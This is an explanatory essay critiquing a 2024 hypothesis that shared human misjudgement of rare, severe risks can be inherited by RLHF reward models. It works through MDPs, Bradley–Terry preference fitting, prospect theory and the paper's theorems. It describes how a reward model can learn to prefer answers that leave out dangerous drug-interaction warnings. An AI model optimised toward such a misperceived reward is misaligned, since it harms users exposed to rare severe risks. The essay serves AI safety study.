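# Human irrationality and rare, severe failures in systems that learn their reward from human feedback

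## How is a reward learned from people's judgements, and what is a black swan?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, a statistical model learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to score well under that model. Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the method its present form in 2017, with agents that learned Atari games from people's choices between stretches of play. The method became widely known in 2022 through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

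A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) propose that such events can arise even in a world that does not change, because people misjudge how likely some events are and how good or bad they would be. If the same people's judgements train an AI system, the system could learn to pursue goals that reflect those errors. Examining this idea requires a model of sequential choice, the procedure that turns judgements into a reward, and an account of how people weigh risks.

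### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Lee and colleagues give a small insurance example in which the premium is 15 and going without insurance carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000. This becomes an MDP if a household faces the same choice every year for ten years.

The state is the situation at a given step. Each year starts in a base state, where the household chooses between two actions, paying or not paying. Transition probabilities are the odds of moving to each possible next state. If the household pays, it always moves to the insured state. If it doesn't pay, it comes through unharmed with probability 0.99 and moves to the loss state with probability 0.01. The reward is a number that scores each outcome, here −15 for being insured, 0 for coming through unharmed and −1,000 for the loss. A policy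 is the rule by which the household chooses, such as "always pay" or "toss a coin". The horizon is the number of steps, here twenty, since each of the ten years has a choice and an outcome. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Without discounting, "always pay" earns −150 over the ten years and "never pay" earns −100 on average.

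The visitation probability records how often a policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. Lee and colleagues count visits with the same discounting as rewards:

visitation of (s, a) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T) × Σ γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

The sum runs over the T steps of the horizon, and the leading factor makes the frequencies add up to one. Their paper prints the reciprocal of that factor by mistake. Under "never pay", the household visits the loss state in 1% of years, and its chance of at least one visit in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Under "always pay", the frequency is zero. Training changes the policy, so it can make an event common or impossible without any change in the world.

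An MDP is stationary when its transition probabilities and rewards stay the same at every step. The insurance problem is stationary, so a household that loses 1,000 in year seven has had bad luck under the same probabilities and rewards that applied in every other year.

### From comparisons to a policy

The insurance reward is easy to write down because it is measured in money. Nobody has a formula for scoring how helpful and honest an answer to a medical question is. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that defining a valid reward is often as hard as solving the task. RLHF therefore involves two rewards. The true reward is how good an outcome is by the standard the designers intend. The learned reward is the system's estimate of the true reward, inferred from people's judgements.

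A true reward may not always exist. Metz and colleagues concede this for cases where only subjective and inconsistent taste can decide, such as aesthetic quality. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method back to control engineering, where success has a clear definition, and notes that the move to human preferences assumes that preferences exist, that numbers can capture them, and that a higher measured reward means better behaviour. The doubt matters less for severe harms, because people disagree far less about whether a fatal overdose is bad than about prose style.

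*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. A language model first learns from worked examples how to answer questions. The amount of data can be modest. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 worked examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and a final round of training on 31,000 prompts, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

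To collect judgements, developers have the model produce two or more answers to the same prompt. An evaluator, a person whose judgements train or test the system, then picks the best. Many interfaces let evaluators say how much better it is on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. He also notes that the winning answer need not be good, since it only had to beat the alternatives shown. Both practices matter for severe failures because the resulting data don't distinguish an answer that lost for a clumsy sentence from one that lost for recommending a lethal dose.

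To get from wins and losses to a numerical reward, developers need an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably an evaluator picks the better option. If β = 1 and A's reward is higher by 2, then e^(−2) is about 0.135, and the evaluator prefers A with probability 1/1.135, or 88%. With the same difference in reward, the evaluator prefers A 73% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.8% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0 the evaluator chooses at random.

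The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every answer's reward changes nothing. Comparisons also cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, because doubling β and halving every reward predicts identical choices. Lambert's textbook version fixes β at 1. The curve also flattens quickly. With β at 1, an answer whose reward is higher by 5 loses about 67 comparisons in 10,000, and one whose reward is higher by 10 loses fewer than one. We therefore learn little about how terrible an answer is from comparing it with a fine one, unless evaluators also compare it with merely bad ones.

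To build a reward model, developers take a language model, replace its usual output with a single score, and adjust it to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the evaluators' choices. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is 0.13; if it scores that answer 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13. The resulting reward model can score any answer, including ones that no evaluator has seen. The formula treats mistakes as random slips around a true ranking. With enough data, these average out, but a mistake that most evaluators share becomes part of the learned reward.

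Training then proceeds by trial. The policy, which is now the language model itself, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for straying from the original model, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

average learned reward − λ × KL divergence

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For each answer the policy produces, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, and then averages. An answer that is now ten times as likely as before contributes ln 10, about 2.3. The weight λ sets the price of this movement. (Much of the literature, including *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025),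 calls the weight β, which has nothing to do with the β of the choice model.)

The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(learned reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one answer scores 2 points above another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by 7.4 when λ = 1 and by 55 when λ = 0.5. The penalty limits the shift towards high-scoring answers, but it does so whether or not their scores are deserved.

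The standard set-up for chatbots is a very short MDP. Lambert describes the prompt as the state and the complete answer as the action, with no transition to another state and usually a horizon of one. Systems that browse, write files or run code over many turns are more like the household with its ten years of choices.

### How much of the judgement is still human

People supplied nearly all the feedback for the first models of this kind. AI now supplies more of it, but Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material, but the entry does not give their shares or state who or what expressed the preferences.

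Cost explains much of the shift from human to AI judgements. By Lambert's figures, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. He says the replacement is uneven. Models now write most of the worked examples for the preliminary stage. In academic studies, AI preference judgements do about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, while people still build the benchmarks and settle the correct answers.

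Another part of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, makes little use of preferences of any kind. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result is the reward. This method drove the rise of "reasoning" models and takes a growing share of computing power, but preferences are still used. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly on checkable problems, then finished with a round that mixed these with preference-based reward models. Human misjudgement can still affect the reward through a badly chosen test, but there is less room for it.

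The AI judge falls between the comparison and the automatic check. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, has a model choose between answers using principles that people wrote. More recent work uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one particular prompt, often written by a model. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, one criterion is that the answer contains exactly five. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the model in training write the rubrics used to grade it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge on the median scores of several leading models, and *ConsistRM* (2026) uses a judge's consistency with itself to reduce the need for human labels. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) instead adds human input, using a limited number of human critiques to supervise a judge's reasoning, and reports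 better critiques and more accurate preferences.

So human judgement still shapes these systems, but more of it arrives indirectly, through written principles, critiques and AI judges that earlier human data helped to form. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has the reverse. That seems fair for everyday preferences, but it is less reassuring for the black-swan hypothesis, which concerns an error that people share. A shared error is a bias, however noisy the rest of the data, and an AI judge trained on people's text and choices could inherit it.

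### Expected utility and prospect theory

To call a judgement of risk mistaken one needs a standard, and the usual standard is expected utility. Lambert and colleagues trace its core to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, whose authors advised weighing a good or an evil together with the probability that it happens. In modern form, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome, a number for how good it is, by its probability, and adds up the products:

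expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

In a single year of the insurance problem, going uninsured has an expected value of 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10, and buying insurance has a value of −15. Someone who cares only about average money should stay uninsured. Lee and colleagues note that people often insure anyway, which they treat as a departure from rationality. But insuring can be rational, because utility can fall faster than money does. A household that would be ruined by a loss of 1,000 has good reason to pay 15 to avoid the risk.

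The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wanted to describe how people do choose. Their cumulative prospect theory, in its 1992 form, replaces money and probability with two curves. The value curve measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the present situation:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The factor 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent 0.88 makes each additional unit count for less than the one before. A loss of 1,000 is 67 times as large as a loss of 15, but on this curve it feels only 40 times as bad (−982 versus −24.4).

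The weighting curve turns a probability p into the weight that it carries in a decision:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.69 for losses. At this value, a 1% chance of loss gets a weight of 4.0%, and a 0.1% chance gets 0.8%. The weight equals the true probability at about 38% and is too low above that, so a 50% chance gets a weight of 45%.

Combining the two curves gives going uninsured a value of 0.040 × (−982), or about −39, compared with −24.4 for paying the premium. The theory therefore predicts that people will insure. This prediction depends on the weighting curve, because with the true probability of 1%, going uninsured would be worth only −9.8 and people would turn the policy down. On these numbers, people give a rare loss too much weight, whereas the black-swan hypothesis requires that they give it too little.

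The theory is called "cumulative" because it ranks the losses from the worst upwards and distorts the running total of their probabilities. If it distorted each probability separately, the weights could add up in ways that make no sense. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 9% chance of losing 100. The larger loss gets a weight of w(0.01), or 4%. The smaller loss gets w(0.10) − w(0.01), or 17% − 4% = 13%.

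Lee and colleagues use the two curves without their specific constants. Their value distortion u turns true rewards into perceived ones, and their probability distortion w turns true probabilities into perceived ones. Each can be any function with a certain general shape.

### Black swans

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the term "black swan" with his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. Vermeulen (2025), in *The black swan paradox*, lists Taleb's three criteria: the event is rare and unpredictable, its impact is extreme, and in hindsight people consider it entirely predictable, although nobody predicted it. Vermeulen gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Pacific tsunami of 2004 as examples.

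Covid-19 shows how hard it is to apply the criteria for a black swan. Many commentators called the pandemic one, but Taleb rejected the label because he considered the pandemic wholly predictable. Vermeulen points out that one of the criteria is that people call the event predictable after it has happened, so Taleb's refusal can be read as evidence for the label. It is also unclear whether the event was the outbreak of the virus or its consequences around the world. Vermeulen would replace the yes-or-no category with a continuum of perceived unpredictability and impact.

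Later users of the term often keep only rarity and severity. Lee and colleagues, for example, introduce black swans as "statistically rare occurrences that carry extremely high risks". This shorter definition is easier to formalize, because in an MDP rarity is a low visitation probability and severity is a very negative reward. It also includes events that Taleb would exclude. A household that knows it faces a 1% risk and goes uninsured may suffer a rare and ruinous loss, but that loss is hardly unpredictable. Taleb's criteria depend on what someone expected, and Lee and colleagues restore that dependence by using the distortions u and w to ask which rare losses people fail to see as possible at all.

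## What does the black-swan hypothesis claim?

In their Hypothesis 1, Lee and colleagues propose that misjudged rewards and probabilities can cause black swans even in an unchanging environment. Most algorithms designed to cope with black swans assume instead that these events come from unpredictable changes in the world. Under that assumption, a trading system fails because the market stops behaving as it did in the training data. The hypothesis implies that the system could also fail in an unchanged market because its builders had misjudged one of the market's permanent risks.

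The two explanations call for different remedies. If the market changed, developers should watch for change and retrain the system on recent data. But if people misjudged the risk, new data that depends on their judgement will contain the same error.

Lee and colleagues call the usual view incomplete, but they don't deny that change also causes disasters. Two of them later emphasised change in *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025), which criticises static safety tests for overlooking how environments evolve. The word "can" also makes Hypothesis 1 a modest claim, since one town that wrongly believes its river can't flood would be enough to make it true. The important questions for AI safety are how often such misjudgements cause disasters and whether AI systems inherit them.

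### Irrationality as a false belief

Lee and colleagues use "irrationality" narrowly to mean rational behaviour based on a false belief. A household that declines fire insurance because it thinks its house can't burn down is irrational in this sense, even though its choice is sensible given that belief, while a household that knows the risk but forgets to pay for insurance is not. Lee and colleagues deal only with subjective probability, one of five sources of irrational behaviour listed by the economists James Opaluch and Kathleen Segerson. The others are regret, reference points, complexity and ambivalence.

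This sense of the word fits awkwardly with prospect theory, the source of the paper's curves. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve applies even to people who know the exact odds. Someone can correctly believe that a risk is 1% and still act as if it were 4%. Lee and colleagues reinterpret the curve as a description of what people perceive. That is a legitimate modelling choice, but a curve fitted to people's decisions can't by itself show that their beliefs are wrong.

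Definition 3 identifies a black swan by its state, action and time step, and the rule for classifying black swans doesn't refer to beliefs. A state-action pair that is a black swan at every time step is an S-black swan ("spatial black swan" in the conference abstract by Lee and colleagues). Any black swan meets this condition over a short enough period, since the period can be a single step, and every black swan meets it in an unchanging world. The rule therefore separates permanent hazards from passing ones, but it doesn't show that misperception caused either. The paper introduces misperception by comparing three MDPs.

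### Three MDPs and two gaps

The ground-truth MDP contains the real states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The human MDP has the same states and actions, but the value distortion u changes the rewards and the probability distortion w changes the visitation probabilities. The human-estimation MDP is a learner's estimate of the human MDP from finite data.

In the insurance problem, an uninsured household actually loses 1,000 in 1% of years. If the household's perception follows the 1992 curves, its human MDP contains a loss of 982 in 4.0% of years. If a learner receives ten years of records drawn from this human MDP, there is about a two-in-three chance that the records contain no loss, in which case the learner estimates the frequency of losses as zero.

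The perception gap is the difference between the ground truth and the human MDP. Lee and colleagues measure it separately for rewards and for visitation probabilities, taking the largest difference over all pairs of state and action. Here the gap in rewards is 18, because the loss of 1,000 feels like 982, and the gap in probabilities is 3 percentage points. The estimation gap is the same measurement between the human MDP and the learner's estimate. For probabilities, it is 4 percentage points if the ten years of records contain no loss. A longer record shrinks the estimation gap, but the estimate then settles at the 4% the household perceives, not the true 1%. The paper's main theorem concerns this contrast between the two gaps.

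The set-up requires people to have the right list of states, so Lee and colleagues add any state people have never thought of to the human MDP, with zero probability of reaching it. A disaster that nobody has imagined is therefore represented the same way as one that people have considered and ruled out. Lee and colleagues also argue that people can misjudge how often a state occurs because they mistake one state for another. For example, a household that mistakes every small burglary for mislaid belongings will think burglary is rarer than it is.

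### The definition of an S-black swan

Definition 4 says which pairs of state and action count as S-black swans. It has two conditions, here in slightly simplified notation:

High-risk: R − u⁻(R) < −C_bs

Rare: w⁻(F + p) = w⁻(F), although 0 < p < ε_bs

The superscript minus marks the curves for losses. In the high-risk condition, R is the true reward, a negative number, and u⁻(R) is the reward as people perceive it. The condition holds when people perceive the loss as smaller than it is by more than a threshold, C_bs. The paper often describes this as overestimating the reward, which for a loss means underestimating the harm. *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), a talk about the paper, calls it optimistic perception.

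The rarity condition depends on a ranking of all state-action pairs from least to most visited. F is the combined probability of everything rarer than the event in question, and p is the event's own probability. If the distortion function w⁻ has the same value at F + p as at F, the event has no perceived weight, so people treat it as impossible even though its probability is between zero and ε_bs. For example, if w⁻ is zero for all probabilities up to 0.5%, a disaster with a probability of 0.1% gets no weight when nothing is rarer than it.

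Lee and colleagues give no numbers for u, but the value curve from 1992 shows what the high-risk condition would involve. On that curve, a loss of L feels like 2.25 × L^0.88. A loss therefore feels larger than it is until L reaches 861, where L^0.12 = 2.25, and smaller than it is beyond that point.

| True loss | Felt loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129 | 29 too large |
| 861 | 861 | none |
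| 10,000 | 7,450 | 2,550 too small |
| 100,000 | 56,500 | 43,500 too small |
| 1,000,000 | 429,000 | 571,000 too small |

If C_bs is 500,000, every loss above about 885,000 meets the condition. These figures are extrapolations far beyond the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects considered gambles of a few hundred dollars at most, so even the crossing point at 861 is outside the tested range, and a loss of a million is thousands of times larger than any loss they considered.

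The crossing point also depends on the unit, because prospect theory doesn't fix the scale on which people feel value. It is $861 if one counts in dollars, but 861 cents, or $8.61, if one counts in cents. In either unit, a loss a thousand times as large feels only about 437 times as bad. It would therefore be safer to read the curve as evidence that people respond too weakly to the scale of a loss than to rely on any particular threshold.

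The 1992 weighting curve, which gives rare losses too much weight, never meets the rarity condition because it rises all the way from zero. Lee and colleagues assume a different curve for losses, one that gives rare events too little weight, but it must also be completely flat somewhere for an event to get no weight at all. But in the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they also write that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, and their insurance example depends on this. Psychological evidence is needed to decide whether the definition describes real people.

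An event's contribution to perceived value is its perceived weight multiplied by its perceived reward, so if the weight is zero, the contribution is zero, however bad people think the event would be. A household that knows how terrible a fire would be but thinks one impossible declines insurance, and so does a household that also underrates the harm. Yet only the second household meets both conditions for an S-black swan. Underrating the harm makes a difference only when people give the event some weight, or when they judge it after it has happened.

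Whether something is an S-black swan also depends on the policy, because p is the probability of visiting it under that policy. The household's loss could be an S-black swan under "never pay" but not under "always pay", where p is zero.

Definition 5 extends the idea to continuous states and actions. It keeps the high-risk condition and requires the weighting curve to have zero slope at the event's place in the running total. But it ranks events from worst reward to best, while Definition 4 ranks them from rarest to most common, and the two orders can give different results. Suppose the curve is flat up to 0.5%, and the events include a disaster with a probability of 0.1% and 600 harmless oddities with a probability of 0.001% each. Under Definition 4, the oddities come first and total 0.6%, so the disaster falls beyond the flat stretch and gets some weight. Under Definition 5, the disaster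 gets no weight because it comes first. The difference matters for language models because almost every individual answer is extremely rare.

Lee and colleagues call a pair of curves "safe" if it produces no S-black swans. Safe curves need not be accurate. Someone who exaggerates every loss never meets the high-risk condition, so their perception is safe by this definition, even though it is badly wrong.

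### Lehman Brothers, a drowning and low blood sugar

The paper's main example is Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. Lee and colleagues write that the bank collapsed within 72 hours without warning, and that only investors' perception changed in that time. As evidence that the environment did not change, they cite a government figure for the bank's capacity to absorb losses, which stayed at 11.7%.

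It is hard to accept that there was no warning, since Lehman had reported a $2.8 billion loss in June. It is also doubtful that the environment stayed the same. A bank that relies on short-term loans fails when its lenders refuse to renew them, so its survival depends partly on what they believe. When the lenders' beliefs changed, the probability of bankruptcy changed for everyone who dealt with the bank.

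Victor Prather's death is a better example of a fixed hazard. On 4 May 1961, he and another pilot rode a balloon to 113,720 feet to test a pressure suit. The test succeeded, and they came down in the ocean as planned. Prather opened his faceplate to breathe fresh air, slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and drowned when his suit filled. The danger of water entering an open suit had not changed, and the planners apparently thought the faceplate was a minor detail.

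Even so, we know what happened but can only guess what the planners believed. If the event is the drowning, they misjudged only its likelihood, since nobody underestimates how bad drowning is. If the event is opening the faceplate, they arguably misjudged how bad that action was. Whether the case meets the high-risk condition therefore depends on how we define the event, and the paper gives no rule for defining it.

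The medical example is hypoglycaemia, a sudden fall in blood sugar. Lee and colleagues argue that a diabetic patient's condition is fairly predictable over a few hours, which makes the environment stationary, and that people may choose the wrong signals for a predictive model. But doctors know that hypoglycaemia is possible and dangerous. The problem described in the paper, that a model trained to reduce average error misses rare episodes, sounds more like an estimation gap than a perception gap.

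These cases illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it. A test would need an environment with known and constant risks, a record of what people believed beforehand, and a comparison with people whose beliefs were accurate. Lee and colleagues ran no experiments, trained no reward model, and studied no evaluators. They mention human preference feedback only in a passing reference to other work.

### From the paper to human feedback

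Applying the hypothesis to RLHF therefore requires extending it. The natural way to do this is to treat the real consequences of a system's behaviour as the ground-truth MDP, evaluators' judgements as the human MDP, and the reward model as the human-estimation MDP. The perception gap is then the error that evaluators share, and the estimation gap is the reward model's error in reproducing their judgements.

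Suppose two answers recommend the same medicine. Answer A is short and pleasant to read, while answer B is duller but warns of a dangerous interaction with another drug. For most readers, A is better by 1 point of reward. For one reader in 10,000, leaving out the warning causes harm worth 50,000 points, which is an expected loss of 5 points per reader. B is therefore better by 4 points of true reward.

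Evaluators who give the interaction no weight perceive A as better by 1 point. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, they choose A 73% of the time, whereas evaluators who weighed the risk correctly would choose it 1.8% of the time. A reward model would recover the perceived difference of 1 point with a typical error of about 0.23 from 100 comparisons and about 0.02 from 10,000. More comparisons increase the learner's confidence that A is better but don't reduce the perception gap of 5 points.

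The correspondence is imperfect because people are judging something different. In the paper, w distorts visitation probabilities, but evaluators compare two answers, and nobody asks them how often the system would produce either. They can instead misjudge the chance that an answer, once given, leads to harm. In the standard chatbot set-up, the MDP ends with the answer, so the harm is part of the answer's reward rather than a later state that the policy visits. Misjudgments of the harm's likelihood and severity become a single error in the learned reward, and nothing in a single comparison corresponds to the rarity condition.

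An answer that the system rarely produces is a different case. If a model writes a lethal answer once in a million attempts, and evaluators compare two answers to each of 33,000 prompts, the chance that they see even one lethal answer is about 6%. Evaluators who never see one haven't judged such answers impossible. The reward model has to estimate the score from other examples, which is an estimation problem even if every evaluator would recognise the danger at once.

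The learner in the paper also receives perceived rewards as numbers, while a reward model usually receives wins and losses from comparisons. The reward model can learn that evaluators underrate a catastrophe relative to a nuisance only if those comparisons somehow connect the two. The paper also models one person with one pair of curves, whereas RLHF uses many evaluators who disagree, so only the errors they share act as a perception gap.

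The paper's model corresponds more closely to systems that take many actions in a row. If evaluators judge a whole session of browsing or running code, they have to consider which later states an action makes more likely, and an action that looks harmless can lead to a rare and severe loss many steps later. In this setting, the likelihood and severity of harm are again separate parts of the model, as they are in the paper.

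## Do the theorems behind the hypothesis hold?

Lee and colleagues support their hypothesis with five theorems. The first three concern whether misperception changes which policy looks best, the fourth compares the perception gap with the estimation gap, and the fifth gives a waiting time until a black swan occurs. Their central idea is that a learner whose data come through distorted perception will settle on the distorted picture however much data it gets, and that acting on that picture can be a mistake. This idea is sound, but many of the details are wrong. Theorem 2 is false as stated, the lower bound in Theorem 4 doesn't follow from its proof, and the formula in Theorem 5 gives impossible answers. These problems appear in both the third version of the preprint and the published ICLR paper.

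One small example will serve for most of the theorems. The operator of a machine can check it before use, at a cost of 15, or skip the check for nothing. Skipping brings a 2% chance of a failure that costs 1,000, while a machine that has passed a check never fails. The true values are:

skip: 0.02 × (−1,000) = −20

check: −15

Checking is better. But an operator who perceives the 2% risk as 0.5% values skipping the check at −5, so they skip it and lose an average of 5 per decision compared with checking.

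### Theorem 1: a single step

Theorem 1 states that in an MDP with one step, the best policy is the same whether one uses the true rewards and probabilities or the distorted ones. The best action is the one with the highest reward R(s, a). The value distortion u never reverses the order of two rewards, so that action also has the highest perceived reward. No transition follows the action, so there are no transition probabilities for w to distort.

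The argument is correct except when u assigns the same value to different losses. Lee and colleagues allow u to be flat in places, so a person may feel that losing 10,000 and losing 1,000,000 are equally bad, and then has no reason to avoid the larger loss.

However, the theorem doesn't apply to gambles. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with their insurance example, correctly pointing out that people still rank a loss of 1,000 below a loss of 15, and a loss of 15 below no loss. But this ranking doesn't settle whether to pay for insurance against a 1% risk. Their model of the insurance problem also has two steps, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it. They suggest that a short horizon may reduce the influence of irrationality, but the theorem supports this only for choices without risk.

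The theorem's assumption can fail for chatbots, even though their standard set-up has a horizon of one, because an answer's true reward already includes the risk of harm. Suppose an operator's question has two possible answers, "skip the check", with a true reward of −20, and "check first", with a true reward of −15. An evaluator who underrates the risk perceives these rewards as −5 and −15. This reverses their order, which violates the assumption that perceived reward is an order-preserving function of true reward.

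The assumption also implies that two equally bad outcomes always seem equally bad to the evaluator, because u depends only on the size of a reward. An evaluator who spots a wrong dose but overlooks an equally dangerous drug interaction doesn't fit the model.

### Theorem 2: two states

Theorem 2 extends the result to any number of steps if the MDP has only two states. Lee and colleagues prove it by working backwards from the last step. If one state is better than the other and rewards come only at the end, an action's value depends only on its chance of leading to the better state. The distortion w preserves the order of probabilities, so the action with the best true chance also has the best perceived chance.

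The theorem requires that rewards come only at the end, but its statement omits this condition. The condition enters in the middle of the proof, where Lee and colleagues set all earlier rewards to zero and cite an assumption in a section whose number is printed as "??". The machine example shows why the assumption is needed. The machine has two states, working and failed. Checking reduces the reward by 15 at the first step, and a failure reduces it by 1,000 at the second. Misperceiving the risk changes the best policy from checking to skipping, which the theorem as stated rules out.

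The same is true of the insurance problem. Lee and colleagues count "insured" as a third state, but charging the 15 when the household pays it would leave only two states, one with a loss and one without. The household faces the same choice either way, and under the 1992 curves it still prefers to insure. The number of states depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem, so it can't be what protects people from error.

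Zero rewards before the last step also conflict with the paper's subject. In a stationary MDP, the reward at the last step must then be zero too, so every policy is equally good.

The proof of Theorem 2 also requires w to rise strictly, so that a higher probability always gets a higher weight. An S-black swan needs a stretch where w is flat, which breaks this requirement. If w is flat up to 0.5%, a procedure with a 0.1% risk of failure looks as safe as one with a 0.4% risk, and the operator may choose the riskier one. So even when rewards before the end are zero, Theorem 2 is guaranteed to hold only for people whose perception can't produce S-black swans.

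### Theorem 3: three states and two steps

Theorem 3 is an existence result. With three states and two steps, there are transition probabilities and rewards for which distorting the probabilities changes the best policy, even if people perceive every reward correctly.

Lee and colleagues argue by contradiction. Comparing two actions with three possible outcomes means weighing one difference in probabilities against another. If the distortion left the choice unchanged for all rewards, it would have to preserve the ratio of those differences. Only an accurate curve, w(p) = p, does this, and their definition of w excludes it.

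The machine gives a shorter proof. Treat "checked" as a third state with a reward of −15, so that the outcomes are 0, −15 and −1,000. Now take any true probability p that someone perceives as a lower number q, and let the loss be L. Skipping really is better when the check costs more than pL, and it looks better when the check costs more than qL. The operator therefore makes a mistake whenever the cost of the check lies between the two:

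qL < cost of the check < pL

With p = 2%, q = 0.5% and L = 1,000, the operator wrongly skips the check if it costs between 5 and 20. Outside that range, the misperception doesn't change the decision. If the operator perceives the risk as 1.9%, the range shrinks to between 19 and 20. If the operator thinks failure is impossible, q is zero and the range runs from 0 to 20, so the operator skips even a check that costs almost nothing.

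The range also grows with the loss. If the failure causes a loss of 1,000,000, an operator who perceives 2% as 0.5% will wrongly reject any check that costs between 5,000 and 20,000. The average loss from one such mistake can approach (p − q)L, or 15,000. This calculation explains better than Theorem 3 why a modest error about probability is dangerous when the harm is extreme.

Lee and colleagues conclude from the first three theorems that, "regardless of the w function", the perceived best policy deviates further from the real one as the number of states and the length of the horizon increase. The theorems don't establish this trend, because two of them describe cases with no deviation and the third shows only that a deviation can occur in a slightly larger case. The trend also can't hold for every w, since an accurate w would produce no deviation at any size.

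A lemma in the paper's appendix gives better support for concern about long horizons. If people's errors about where each action leads, added up over all possible next states, never exceed 0.01, then their beliefs about which states and actions come up at step t can be wrong by at most 0.01 × t, or 0.2 after 20 steps. Small errors can accumulate in systems that take many actions, but 0.2 is an upper limit, and the actual error may stay small.

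### Theorem 4: more data and the perception gap

The first three theorems apply the distortion to transition probabilities, and the last two apply it to visitation probabilities. Theorem 4, the main result, has two parts. In the first, a learner estimates how good a policy is from a record of events as people perceive them, and the estimate converges to the policy's perceived value as the record grows.

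If an operator's records show failures in 0.5% of unchecked runs when the true rate is 2%, a learner's estimate of the value of skipping the check converges to −5 instead of −20. The estimate typically differs from −5 by 2.2 with 1,000 records and by 0.07 with a million.

This part of the theorem relies on standard statistics and includes a convergence rate. If the largest perceived loss multiplied by the steepest slope of w is 1,000, Lee and colleagues' bound implies that about 88,000 observations are enough to bring the estimate within 10 of the perceived value with 95% probability. The bound assumes independent observations, but successive steps of an MDP usually depend on one another. The theorem also claims convergence for every policy, which requires that someone tries every relevant action; records from an operator who always checks, for example, contain no information about skipping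 the check.

Lee and colleagues use Lemma 1 to explain how the records become distorted. According to the lemma, for any curve w, some relabelling of states produces exactly the distorted frequencies. This fails when there are only a few states. If an uninsured household suffers a loss in 1% of years, swapping or merging the labels "loss" and "no loss" can make the recorded frequency 0%, 1%, 99% or 100%, but never 4%. The proof avoids the problem by assuming that rewards fill a continuous range. The general idea is still reasonable, because occasional mistakes can produce frequencies that a fixed relabelling can't. A household that also recorded a loss in 3% of its harmless years would record losses in about 4% of all years.

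The conclusion depends on the data having passed through the distortion. A learner with an accurate log of failures would converge to 2% and value skipping at −20, whatever the operator believed. The first part of Theorem 4 therefore doesn't imply that misperceptions are permanent.

### The lower bound in Theorem 4

The second part of Theorem 4 is meant to show that the difference between the perceived and the true value of a policy can't fall below a certain amount. That amount is a constant multiple of

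[(R_max − R_bs) × ε_min − R_bs × ε_bs] × (R_max − R_bs) × C_bs / R_max²

R_max is the largest possible loss. R_bs is the loss at which people start to underrate the harm by more than the threshold C_bs. S-black swans have probabilities between ε_min and ε_bs.

In this example, R_max = 1,000, C_bs = 100, ε_bs = 0.01 and ε_min = 0.005. If R_bs = 200, the expression in square brackets is 800 × 0.005 − 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the bound is 2 × 800 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.16. If R_bs = 600, the expression is 400 × 0.005 − 600 × 0.01 = −4, and the bound is −4 × 400 × 100 / 1,000,000 = −0.16. An absolute difference is never negative, so the theorem provides no information in the second case.

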